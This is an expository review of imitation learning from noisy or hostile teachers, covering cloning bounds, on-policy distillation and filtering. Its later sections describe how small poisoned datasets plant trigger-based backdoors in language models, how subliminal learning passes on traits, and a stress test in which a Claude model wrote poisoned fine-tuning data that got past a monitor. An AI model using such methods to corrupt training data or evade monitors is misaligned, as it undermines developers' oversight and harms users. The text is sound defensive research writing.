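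The vote fails when people share a misconception, but a clone can still benefit if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of chemistry questions correctly, and a chemist does the reverse. Each is right 60% of the time on an even mix of questions. If the lawyer writes 80% of the legal text and the chemist writes 80% of the chemistry text, a clone that samples from this mixture of writers is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the time. If both write equally about everything, it scores 60%, and if each writes 80% of the text on the other's subject, it scores 42%. Abreu and colleagues simulated specialists who each knew 1% or 10% of the facts, and found nearly perfect accuracy when there were enough specialists and they kept closely to their own subjects.

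They also asked questions that no single writer could answer, because each required two facts known by different specialists. A model answered 34% of these correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When it first wrote down the intermediate fact, which splits the unfamiliar question into two familiar ones, its accuracy rose above 60%.

### A teacher who errs at every step

The vote assumes that the training data contain enough good decisions in the states where the clone needs them. In June 2026, Sriraman and colleagues showed how badly this can fail in a long task. As in the junction example, their teacher mixes a good policy π* with a corruption ν at a rate η:

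π_teacher(action | state) = (1 − η) · π*(action | state) + η · ν(action | state)

The learner is judged against π*, which it never observes directly. With η = 0.1, the chance that a 50-step recording contains no corrupted actions is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 1 in 194. For 100 steps, the chance is about 1 in 38,000.

A recording with an error in it may still be useful, so this calculation alone doesn't prove that learning is hard. The proof uses a task in which one error makes the rest of a recording worthless:

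1. The task is a corridor of H states. In each state, one action leads to the next state and every other action leads to a dead end.
2. There are two candidate policies. They agree everywhere except in the last state, where one chooses action A and the other chooses action B.
3. Before the last state, every corrupted action leads to the dead end, where both candidates behave identically. In the last state, the corruption picks A or B with equal probability.
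4. A recording therefore helps to distinguish the candidates only if it reaches the last state, which happens with probability (1 − η)^(H−1).

With η = 0.1 and H = 50, about one recording in 175 reaches the last state. The learner needs about 520 recordings to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one that does. For H = 100 it needs about 100,000, and for H = 200 nearly 4 billion. If the reward depends entirely on the last action, a learner that picks the wrong candidate gets no reward.

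No cleverer analysis of the recordings solves this problem, because the information is missing. Sriraman and colleagues prove a lower bound of this kind for every method that learns only from recordings, even when the learner knows η and ν. They also prove a nearly matching upper bound. If there are N candidate policies, each of which always takes the same action in the same state, the number of recordings needed to come within ε of the good policy's reward is of order

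(1 − η)^−(H+2) · log N / ε

when the total reward is at most 1. For H = 100, the exponential factor is about 46,000 if η = 0.1 but only 2.8 if η = 0.01. Behaviour cloning is therefore still practical when the teacher makes at most about one error per episode. With a clean expert the factor disappears, as in the earlier guarantee for behaviour cloning with the log loss.

### Marking the student's own attempts

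*On-policy distillation* moves the teacher's supervision to states the student reaches itself. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) defines it as having a language model generate its own responses and supervising them with the teacher's next-token probabilities. Training then adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities at each token closer to the teacher's. DAgger had applied the same idea to driving.

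In the corridor, this removes the bottleneck, because a student following either candidate policy reaches the last state every time. A wrong answer from the teacher at step 3 affects only the training signal for step 3, because the student's own action determines the next state. At the last state, the teacher recommends the right action with probability 0.95, so a few attempts are enough to tell the candidates apart.

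For the general result, Sriraman and colleagues compare the teacher's answers in the states the student visits with the answers a noisy version of the student would give there. If each candidate policy always takes the same action in a given state, a small difference between these answers implies that the student is close to the good policy. The conversion introduces a factor of order 1/(1 − η)², which is 1.23 for η = 0.1 and does not depend on the length of the task.

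They turn this into an algorithm called NAIL, which begins by giving every candidate policy equal weight. In each round, it acts with a weighted mixture of the candidates and asks the teacher for an action in every state it visits. It then raises the weights of the candidates that best explain the answers. The number of attempts it needs is at most of order

H² · log N / ( (1 − η)² · ε² )

Doubling H from 50 to 100 multiplies this bound by 4 and, with η = 0.1, the bound for recordings by 194. Both bounds omit constant factors and describe the worst case, so recordings can still be the better choice for a short task.

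NAIL's guarantee assumes that the learner knows η and ν, which is seldom realistic. A related algorithm works without this knowledge if the good policy always takes the same action in the same state and the corruption gives no action a probability above ρ, where

η(1 + ρ) < 1

The teacher then takes the right action with probability at least 1 − η and any particular wrong action with probability at most ηρ. Under the condition, 1 − η is larger than ηρ, so the right action wins the vote. If all the errors can fall on one action, ρ is 1 and the teacher must err less than half the time. If they are spread evenly over 100 wrong actions, ρ is 0.01 and the teacher can err up to 99% of the time. Interaction with the teacher gets the learner to the states it needs to see, but the learner still relies on the errors being scattered to recognise the right action.

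### Adding 31 numbers

Sriraman and colleagues tested these ideas on modular addition. A small model had to add 31 numbers, writing down the remainder of each running total after division by 7. They made the teacher by corrupting a model that did this perfectly. In the noisy version, each total had a 20% chance of being replaced with a random digit from 0 to 6, and after the first wrong total, every later one was random.

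A random digit is sometimes correct, so the probability that a recording contains no errors is (0.8 + 0.2/7)³¹, or about 1 in 340. Three million recordings therefore include roughly 9,000 with no errors. The teacher had needed about 160,000 correct examples to reach perfect accuracy, so it isn't surprising that behaviour cloning failed to learn the task.

Standard on-policy distillation also failed, both when the student learned to predict tokens sampled from the teacher and when the teacher scored tokens sampled by the student. The two versions based on NAIL reached perfect accuracy. The main difference is that the student always writes its most likely token in the NAIL versions, whereas it samples at a temperature of 1 in the standard method.

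A student that matches a noisy teacher and samples from its own distribution makes errors as often as the teacher does. Its attempts go off course just as early, after which the teacher's answers are random. Choosing the most likely token at every step works like a vote and keeps the attempt on course. With an uncorrupted teacher, cloning learned fastest, while one version of standard distillation stayed near chance because the student's own sampling errors still made the teacher's later answers random.

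### School mathematics with a teacher that scores zero

The other experiment used GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The teacher was Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, and the student was the version with 270 million. At a temperature of 1, the clean setting, the teacher solved 59.9% of the test problems. At a temperature of 4, the noisy setting, it solved none and often produced gibberish. The student initially solved 9.1%.

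| Training method | Teacher at temperature 1 | Teacher at temperature 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | well below the other methods | 0% |
| Standard on-policy distillation | up to about 40% | 0% |
| NAIL versions | up to about 40% | some improvement on 9.1% |

The paper's main text describes only one of the two NAIL versions as effective with the noisy teacher, but its appendix says both improved on the student's original score.

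A teacher sampled at a high temperature can help even if it never solves a problem, because raising the temperature does not change how its tokens rank by probability. Suppose the right token has a probability of 99.99% and 10,000 others share the rest equally. At a temperature of 4, the probability of the right token falls to about 1%, so a long solution will almost certainly go wrong. But each wrong token has a probability of only 0.01%, so the right one is still 100 times as likely as any other. A vote removes scattered errors like these, so the experiment is weak evidence about a teacher that consistently misunderstands a type of problem. Few people would also choose a model at a temperature of 4 as a teacher.

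On-policy distillation can also improve a student at the task used for training but make it worse at others, according to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026). In one of the cases it cites, a model for images and text improved slightly on the kind of data it was trained on but got worse on video.

### Do mistakes lead back to the right path?

The exponential result seems to conflict with the performance of the chess models, which learned only from recordings of weak players and outperformed those players. A chess game can last 40 moves, and weak players rarely finish one without an error. Cloned pilots also avoided their teachers' errors, in flights of up to 1,000 recorded decisions.

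The difference lies in what happens after an error. Suppose a demonstrator on the right path leaves it with probability η at each step, and a demonstrator off the path returns with probability r. Over a long episode, departures and returns balance, and the share of time on the path settles at

r / (r + η)

With η = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the demonstrator is on the path 83% of the time, however long the episode lasts. At the 50th step, about 83 of 100 recordings are on the path and show what to do there, and most of them show it correctly. With r = 0, fewer than one in 100 is still on the path at that step. The corridor is an example of r = 0. A pilot who overcorrects has r above 0, because the pilot usually brings the aircraft back to the planned course.

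A chess player can't undo a blunder, but the moves that follow are still sensible attempts to play the new position. Other players reach similar positions without blundering, so the clone can learn from these moves. This works only if the model generalises between similar positions, since most positions after about the 15th move occur only once in the data. Zhang and colleagues found that their model's internal representations grouped positions partly by which side was winning, which suggests that it did generalise.

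Strictly speaking, r is always zero in text, because a wrong token stays in the state, but the effect of the error depends on what the writer does next. A spelling mistake in an essay hardly affects the following paragraph. Someone who makes a mistake while adding a column of numbers usually keeps adding correctly from the wrong total, so each later line is still a good example of how to add a number. If the teacher in the modular-addition experiment had done this, it would have written a correct next total about 83% of the time at every step, and a clone that always chose the most likely digit could have learned the task from recordings. Sriraman and colleagues deliberately made everything after the first error random, which they describe as a pessimistic model of how errors spread in long chains of reasoning.

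They also varied the amount of noise and the number of totals. In some of the milder settings, behaviour cloning learned faster from slightly noisy recordings than from clean ones. They compare this to robot learning, where adding noise to demonstrations shows the learner states away from the usual path. The comparison is imperfect because their noisy recordings contain random digits after an error rather than recoveries.

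### Fine-tuning on filtered and corrected answers

A common way to deal with an imperfect teacher is to discard wrong answers. In STaR (2022) and several later methods, a model generates solutions and then learns from those that pass a check. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes such methods as reward-weighted fine-tuning, which weights each solution's log-probability by its reward. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this is the same filter that robot researchers use when they keep only successful episodes, and it likewise lets through faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. It also wastes data when a discarded solution contains many good steps, and it can't detect harmful traits that a teacher passes on through correct answers.

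Several studies have found that the rejected solutions are useful for training. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on model-written solutions with wrong final answers can improve reasoning more than fine-tuning on correct solutions written by people. It suggests that this is because the model-written text is closer to what the student would write itself and because many of the intermediate steps are right. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) finds that training on solutions with wrong answers remains competitive with training on correct ones, including when the training questions come from science and the test includes mathematics.

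Other results set limits to this. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) cites one study in which shuffling or deleting reasoning steps did more damage than wrong final answers, and another in which training on wrong-answer solutions improved the original model, but training on correct ones improved it more. *Fine-Tuned Thoughts* (2025) trained models to answer questions about industrial equipment. When it deliberately paired explanations with wrong answers that did not follow from them, accuracy fell by between 13.3% and 21.4%.

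The form of the log loss may reconcile these findings. The loss has a term for every token, so in a 500-token solution with one wrong step, most of the terms may still reward good reasoning. But an answer that contradicts its explanation trains the model to ignore the reasoning when it gives its final answer, which is what the test scores.

The evidence so far is discouraging for correcting the errors instead of filtering them out. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) cites an earlier finding that fine-tuning on recorded corrections fails because the mistakes in the recordings don't match those the student makes. For much the same reason, ALVINN needed training images from the positions it would drift into. The paper's method therefore keeps only corrections that begin at points the student is likely to reach, then uses ordinary supervised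 fine-tuning.

In November 2026, *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* reported a small test that used corrections of a student model's own mistakes. The researchers took questions that the student got right only some of the time. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, marked an error in each wrong solution and wrote an instruction for repairing it. A teacher that could see the right solution then continued from the error, and the researchers kept the continuations that passed a check. They had 125 questions for one student model, with 25 held back for testing, and 102 for a larger one, with 20 held back.

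Training on more corrections made the students better at predicting corrections they had not seen, but it did not reliably make them better at recovering from errors, and their general accuracy sometimes fell. The mistakes came from the model itself, so unfamiliarity with them is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The students may have learned to continue after an error that someone else had located without learning to notice errors as they wrote.

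## Demonstrations meant to mislead or to resist copying, 2019 to 2026

Most of the flawed demonstrators discussed so far made unintentional mistakes, and their scattered errors could cancel out in a vote. Someone who wants the clone to fail can choose errors that don't cancel. The owner of a good policy may want to show it in use without letting others copy it, and a teacher can pass on a harmful trait through recordings that look harmless.

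### A small share of the data and most of a state

A driving dataset might contain 10,000 honest decisions, five of them made at a level crossing where the red light is flashing but the barrier has stuck open. All five drivers stop. If someone adds 20 recordings of the car driving on at the same crossing, these hostile recordings make up only 0.2% of the data but 80% of the decisions at the crossing (20 of 25). Maximum likelihood matches the proportions of actions recorded in each state, so a clone that samples its actions drives on 80% of the time there, and one that takes the most likely action always drives on.

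In general, let ε be the hostile share of all decisions. Let h(s) be the fraction of the hostile decisions that fall in state s, and g(s) the same fraction for the honest ones. Then

hostile share in state s = ε·h(s) / [ ε·h(s) + (1 − ε)·g(s) ]

The hostile share at a state can be large even when ε is small. If the honest drivers never visit the state, g(s) is zero and the hostile share is 100%, however much honest data there is. By contrast, an honest driver who makes 20 mistakes in 10,000 decisions usually spreads them over many states, where correct decisions outnumber them.

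More honest data helps only if it includes the crossing. At five visits per 10,000 decisions, it takes more than 40,000 honest decisions for the honest examples at the crossing to outnumber the 20 hostile ones. Ordinary testing may also miss the problem, because a test of 1,000 random honest decisions has a 61% chance of not including the crossing. This fits the finding by Kalra and colleagues that clones trained on tampered demonstrations can score almost as well on their normal task as clones trained on clean ones.

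### Keeping the demonstrations that agree

Hussein and colleagues try to identify hostile demonstrations from the recordings alone. Their method describes behaviour by features of the state and action, and considers policies whose average features match those of the demonstrations. Many policies match, so it picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one. It also gives each demonstration a weight between 0 and 1, and chooses the weights that make this policy as predictable as possible:

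minimise over weights the maximum over matching policies of the policy's entropy

The weights must add up to M, the smallest number of demonstrations the user is prepared to trust. The reasoning is that a hostile demonstration conflicts with the others, which makes the matching policy more random, and that lowering its weight removes the conflict.

The derivation in their appendix ends in a more familiar form. Apart from notation, it is

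minimise over policies and weights (1/M) · the sum of (weight of a demonstration × its average log loss)

For a given policy, this sum is smallest when the M demonstrations the policy fits best have weight 1 and the others have weight 0. The method is therefore behaviour cloning on the M demonstrations that a single policy can fit most closely.

They first tested it on a 5-by-5 grid. With two correct demonstrations and one hostile one, the hostile one got zero weight and the policy was 83% accurate. With two correct demonstrations and three random ones, the random ones got zero weight and accuracy was 92%. Two correct demonstrations alone gave 100% accuracy. The lower figures may be due to the correct demonstrations rather than the rejected ones. The 100% test used two different correct demonstrations, while each of the other tests used one correct demonstration twice, which probably covered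 fewer squares.

They then tested the method on two standard control tasks, driving an underpowered car out of a valley and swinging up a two-part pendulum. They made hostile demonstrations by swapping the expert's actions, so that a push left became a push right. When most demonstrations were correct, the method kept its performance, while ordinary behaviour cloning got worse. Once hostile demonstrations outnumbered correct ones, every method they tested behaved more or less at random.

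On the grid, random demonstrations could outnumber correct ones without doing much harm, because they contradict each other and no policy fits them well. Demonstrations with every action swapped are as consistent as the originals, so nobody can tell from the recordings alone which set is right.

The method therefore assumes that honest demonstrators are consistent as well as numerous. Take six honest drivers who each brake at a junction 80% of the time, and four hostile ones who never brake. The average log loss for the best policy depends on which demonstrations the method keeps:

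| Demonstrations kept | M = 5 | M = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest drivers only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four hostile drivers, and honest ones to make up the number | 0.44 | 0.58 |

If the user correctly trusts six demonstrations, the method keeps the six honest drivers. If the user cautiously trusts only five, it keeps the four hostile drivers and one honest one, and learns to brake 16% of the time. Although most of the drivers are honest, their occasional lapses make them look less trustworthy than the hostile drivers, who always do the wrong thing.

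Hussein and colleagues define a hostile demonstration as any that does not follow an optimal policy for the task, which includes demonstrations by honest beginners. This broad definition suits their method, which responds to disagreement whatever its cause.

### Judging demonstrations in pieces

Discarding a whole demonstration wastes any good part of it. Dasgupta (2023), in *Divide and Repair*, therefore judges each demonstration in segments. He works at the US Naval Research Laboratory, and his method goes as follows:

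1. Cut every demonstration into two or three equal segments.
2. Compare each segment with the same part of demonstrations known to be clean. One measure counts how often the two share states and actions. The other, the Fréchet distance, measures how far apart the two paths get when both are followed forwards, at whatever speeds keep them closest together.
3. Let a classifier accept or reject the segment on the basis of these two measures.
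4. Accept a rejected segment anyway if it earned almost as much reward as a clean one, since it may show a new way of doing the task.
5. Train a separate policy for each segment and switch between them at run time.

The tests used LunarLander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. A trained program supplied 1,000 clean demonstrations. Dasgupta altered 30%, 60% or 90% of them, changing 30%, 60% or 90% of the actions in each altered one. The table gives the median reward for some of the tests with two segments per demonstration and changes towards the end.

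| Demonstrations altered | Actions changed in each | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 269 | 269 |
| 60% | 30% | 144 | 277 |
| 60% | 90% | −100 | 269 |
| 90% | 30% | 128 | 276 |
| 90% | 90% | −528 | 269 |

The clone needed no repair when 30% of the demonstrations were hostile. It was damaged at 60%, as one would expect if it copies the action most demonstrations take in each state.

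The repaired scores depend heavily on the clean demonstrations. In all twelve settings where the classifier rejected both halves, the reward after repair was 268.76, presumably because the learner then used only the clean set. In the six settings where it rejected just one half, the rewards ranged from 261 to 277, so keeping the other half changed the score by less than 9 points in either direction. With three segments, keeping one helped more, raising the score from 255.52 to 271 or 276.

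Dasgupta's method worked when 90% of the contributed demonstrations were hostile, so it doesn't need an honest majority. It does require the user to trust the clean set and the reward. The clean set alone was enough to learn the task in these tests, so they don't show how the method would do with a clean set too small for that.

### When clean data makes the poison work

*Data poisoning* means adding training examples to change what a model learns. The aim is often a *backdoor*, bad behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) showed that clean examples can strengthen the effect of poisoned ones, although one would expect them to dilute it.

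Clarke and colleagues' simplest experiment uses a small network that reads handwritten digits. The training set contains 500 poisoned images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label 7, and 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. After training, the network read 9.8% of new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 if they had the patch. When 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch were added to the training set, the figure rose to 60.5%. In both cases, the network read at most 0.3% of new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 if they lacked the patch.

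The clean images matter because every 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the original set has both a patch and the label 7. The network can therefore fit that set by learning to label these digits 7 with or without the patch. That rule doesn't fit the clean images, so the network has to use the patch. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the rate to 6.2%.

Language models behaved similarly. In one experiment, the poisoned examples gave a user called Michael obsolete names for American birds, while the clean examples gave other users current bird names. In another, the poisoned examples were answers that exploited a flaw in a task's grading, under a prompt that asked for exactly that, while the clean examples were ordinary answers under an ordinary prompt. Developers sometimes add a prompt requesting bad behaviour during training so that the model connects the behaviour with the request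 and behaves well without it.

| Trait tested, with the trigger present | Poisoned share of the mixture | Poisoned data only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading other digits as 7 | 4.3% | 9.8% | 60.5% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century | 2.9% | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving harmful or hostile answers | 20% | 6.7% | 15.7% |

The increase in the last row is smaller, but every training set in that experiment had 970 examples, so the mixture contained only a fifth as many poisoned examples as the poisoned-only set. The untrained model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time, and the model trained on the mixture gave them 4.5% of the time under the ordinary prompt, so a test without the trigger would have found almost no difference.

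A formula from a simple regression model gives the share L of the trait that the model learns to show when the trigger is present:

L = 1 / ( 1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c) )

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. Training also tends to keep the model close to its original behaviour. This has the same effect as adding examples that don't show the trait, a of them with the task alone and c with the trigger alone. For illustration, Clarke and colleagues set a to 50 and c to 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to 0.76, but adding 100,000 clean examples of an unrelated task leaves it at 0.03.

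The level-crossing calculation can't predict this effect because it treats each state separately. A neural network uses the same weights for many states, so what it learns in one state depends on the data from others.

Other studies that Clarke and colleagues review found that clean data was harmless or somewhat helpful. In 2025, Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of the amount of clean text. This agrees with the level-crossing calculation, in which all the examples of a state are hostile if no honest example contains it. Rando and Tramèr instead studied training on people's preferences between answers, and found that poisoning less than about 5% of the data was not enough to create a backdoor that works on any prompt.

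The new effect depends on the trigger and on similar clean data. In one experiment, the model needed about 500 poisoned examples to learn the trait at all. The evidence comes from two small language models and one image classifier, and Clarke and colleagues have not tested pretraining. But the effect undermines the obvious precaution of training a test model on only a suspicious batch of data and checking whether the model misbehaves.

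### A teacher built to resist copying

The hostile demonstrations described so far contain bad actions or wrong answers. Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, instead looked for a set of policies that each do the task reasonably well but produce a bad clone when someone trains it on demonstrations from all of them.

The owner trains two policies. For each episode, the owner picks one of them at random and follows it to the end. The recordings don't show which policy was in use, so a clone that sees only the current state learns a mixture of the two, just as a language model learns a mixture of its writers. Training maximises

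J(ensemble) − β · J(clone)

so the owner gives up some performance in order to reduce the clone's. A larger β puts more weight on harming the clone.

The task was to reach one corner of a 10-by-10 grid from a random starting square within 100 steps.

| Policies | Average steps: owner | Average steps: clone |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to resist copying | 16.24 | 44.27 |
| Ordinary pair with similar performance | 16.74 | 16.67 |
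| Best possible policy | 9 | – |

The clone took 2.7 times as many steps as the policies it copied, even though it was trained on a million recorded decisions. The protection required the owner to use policies that took 80% more steps than the best possible policy.

The size of the gap is surprising, because switching between policies should not normally make a clone slower on average. The number of visits to a square equals the number of episodes that start there plus arrivals from elsewhere. With unlimited data, the clone takes each action in each square in the same proportion as the recordings do, so the recorded visit counts satisfy this equation for the clone too. If every recorded episode reaches the goal, the clone therefore takes as many steps on average as the policies it copied.

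For example, the start and the goal might each connect to both ends of a row of nine squares. One policy crosses the row from left to right and the other from right to left, and each takes ten steps in total. A clone of both policies goes left or right at random in every square of the row. It also averages ten steps, because it sometimes wanders back and forth and sometimes reaches the goal in only two steps. With a deadline of ten steps, however, the clone reaches the goal in only 76% of attempts, while the original policies always do.

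The ordinary pair in the table fits this argument, since its clone was equally fast. The gap for the resistant pair must therefore come from episodes that never reached the goal or from the way the study fitted the clone. Some episodes did fail to reach the goal, because the policies learned to stand still in squares next to it until time ran out. One such episode can add as many as 100 records of standing still in a square that the other policy passes through in one step, much like the 20 recordings at the level crossing. Zhan and colleagues do not say how much of the gap these episodes explain.

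The protection also depends on the imitator having no memory. In preliminary tests, policies were trained against an observer that used the episode so far to infer which policy was in use. The resulting policies were either optimal or performed very badly, and in both cases the clone did about as well as the originals. A language model's state contains all the text so far, so its owner could not rely on switching between policies for protection.

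### Why an owner would want this

Zhan and colleagues point out that others can clone a deployed robot's policy, or a person's, without the owner's consent. A company that has paid for years of training may have good reason to stop a competitor from reproducing the result by filming its robots at work. The owner has not offered to teach anyone, so the imitator has little reason to expect demonstrations made in good faith.

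Safety is another reason to make a program hard to copy. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, studied programs that balance a pole on a cart. They found that someone who had only watched such a program could train a copy and use it to find small disturbances that made the original fail. The copies were useful for this even before they had learned to balance the pole well.

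As a defence, Behzadan and Hsu suggest that the owner choose at random among actions whose expected reward is within a fixed tolerance of the best. They did not test this, and their outline of the algorithm reverses the inequality, so it would choose only among actions outside that tolerance.

With the inequality corrected, the defence would probably do little to stop a competitor. In the bound by Foster and colleagues, random choices make copying harder only insofar as they affect the reward, and these choices hardly affect it. The clone would act as unpredictably as the original and do the task about as well. The defence may work better against an attacker who needs to know exactly what the original will do in a given state.

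### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a trait through data that have nothing to do with it, an effect known as *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and repeat it:

1. Tell a teacher model that it loves cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
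2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a student on the 10,000 or so lists that remain, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

In some settings the student names the teacher's favourite far more often than before. A reader of the lists would notice nothing about cats, and the filter in the second step can't remove the effect.

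The least-mean-squares rule that trained the Adaline gives a rough idea of how this is possible. Suppose teacher and student are single linear units with the same weights, except that the teacher's include a change Δ that produces the trait. On an input x, the teacher's output exceeds the student's by Δ·x, so one training step changes the student's weights by

μ (Δ·x) x

The dot product of this step with Δ is μ(Δ·x)², which is never negative. Every example, whatever its subject, therefore moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it unchanged.

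In a deep network, this argument holds only for small changes from a common starting point, because the weights of two separately initialised networks don't correspond to each other. This fits Cloud and colleagues' finding, restated by Clarke and colleagues, that teacher and student must share an initialisation. The argument is still only a guide, since the teacher in these experiments gets its trait from a prompt and not from different weights.

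Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They fine-tuned with LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect appeared only when the size of the addition, called its rank, was neither too small nor too large, and the best rank varied from one animal to another. When they trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared.

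The effect also depended on the system prompt, a short text that comes before the user's question. The students showed the preference mainly under the prompt used in fine-tuning, which in effect gave them an unplanned backdoor. One student originally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After fine-tuning under the model's default prompt on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with that prompt but only 12.9% without a prompt. Another student, fine-tuned under a different prompt, reached 97.9% with that prompt and 0.9% with the default one.

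Clarke and colleagues saw some transmission when they trained all the weights, although in most of those runs it disappeared later in training. The effect can therefore occur without LoRA, but it depends on training details that people choose for other reasons.

Their main experiment on number lists shows how unreliable a negative result can be. They told a teacher to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists for a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the instruction, the student answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German. The regression formula, with its illustrative constants, gives 3% without the added lists and 76% with them. Training on 20 times as many of Michael's lists and no others produced German answers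 at most 4% of the time.

By contrast, taking 25% of the data from an unbiased teacher almost eliminated transmission in a study by Schrodi and colleagues. The difference is probably due to the trigger. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the lists, the rate of German answers fell to zero in all nine settings they tried.

Clarke and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that a trait could spread like this without anyone intending it. Developers sometimes train one model on the answers of several specialised ones. If the model that supplied the medical answers has an unnoticed fault, medical questions could trigger that fault in the new model, with the other models' answers providing the contrast. Tests without medical questions would then miss it.

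Other harmless-looking data do not depend on a shared initialisation. The old bird names, for example, came from a book published in 1838, not from a teacher model. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) reports a stress test at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A Claude model had to write fine-tuning examples that would make a small model misaligned but still get past a monitor much like Anthropic's own. After enough attempts it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play.

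### What a learner can check alone

Suppose a learner has only recordings of drivers at a level crossing, where half stop and half drive on. Either group could be the hostile one, and the recordings would be the same in both cases, so no analysis of them can identify which group is hostile. For much the same reason, behaviour alone cannot separate a person's goals from their mistakes. Without a trusted reward or a second source, the learner has to assume something about the honest demonstrators, such as that they are the majority in every state that matters.

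The learner can make that assumption more plausible by counting people instead of recordings. If five drivers stopped at the crossing and one contributor supplied all 20 recordings of driving on, counting one vote per person gives a five-to-one majority for stopping. This method requires evidence that no one is using several accounts, which the recordings alone don't provide.

Developers can take some precautions without knowing which examples are bad. If the teacher is a language model, they can train the learner from a different base model than the teacher's, which should prevent subliminal learning but not the effect of the bird names. They can also remove features that reveal an example's source, such as a template that only one source uses, so that these features can't serve as triggers. Clarke and colleagues suggest this but have not tested it. It would not help with a trigger that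 is part of the task, such as the red light at the crossing.

Screening the content is the usual check. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) asks language models to predict from a dataset's content how misaligned it will make a model, and uses the predictions to decide which examples to drop. One test used UltraChat, a set of conversations that already passes OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data. Filtering with the forecasts led to the least added misalignment in all four models trained on it, although an ordinary classifier did equally well in one of them. The learner also has to trust the forecasting models' judgement. Passing the screening is weaker evidence if whoever wrote the data could practise against the same monitor, as the Claude model did in the test by Balcells Obeso and colleagues.

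The learner can also test the finished clone, but random tests rarely hit an unknown trigger. If the trigger appears in one prompt in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of including it at least once. A prompt that only resembles the trigger may be enough. Clarke and colleagues tried one that did not mention exploiting the grading, and it produced misaligned answers 9.5% of the time, compared with 15.7% for the real trigger and 5.0% for the untrained model under the same prompt. The tester still has to judge which answers are misaligned, and the demonstrations do not supply that judgement.
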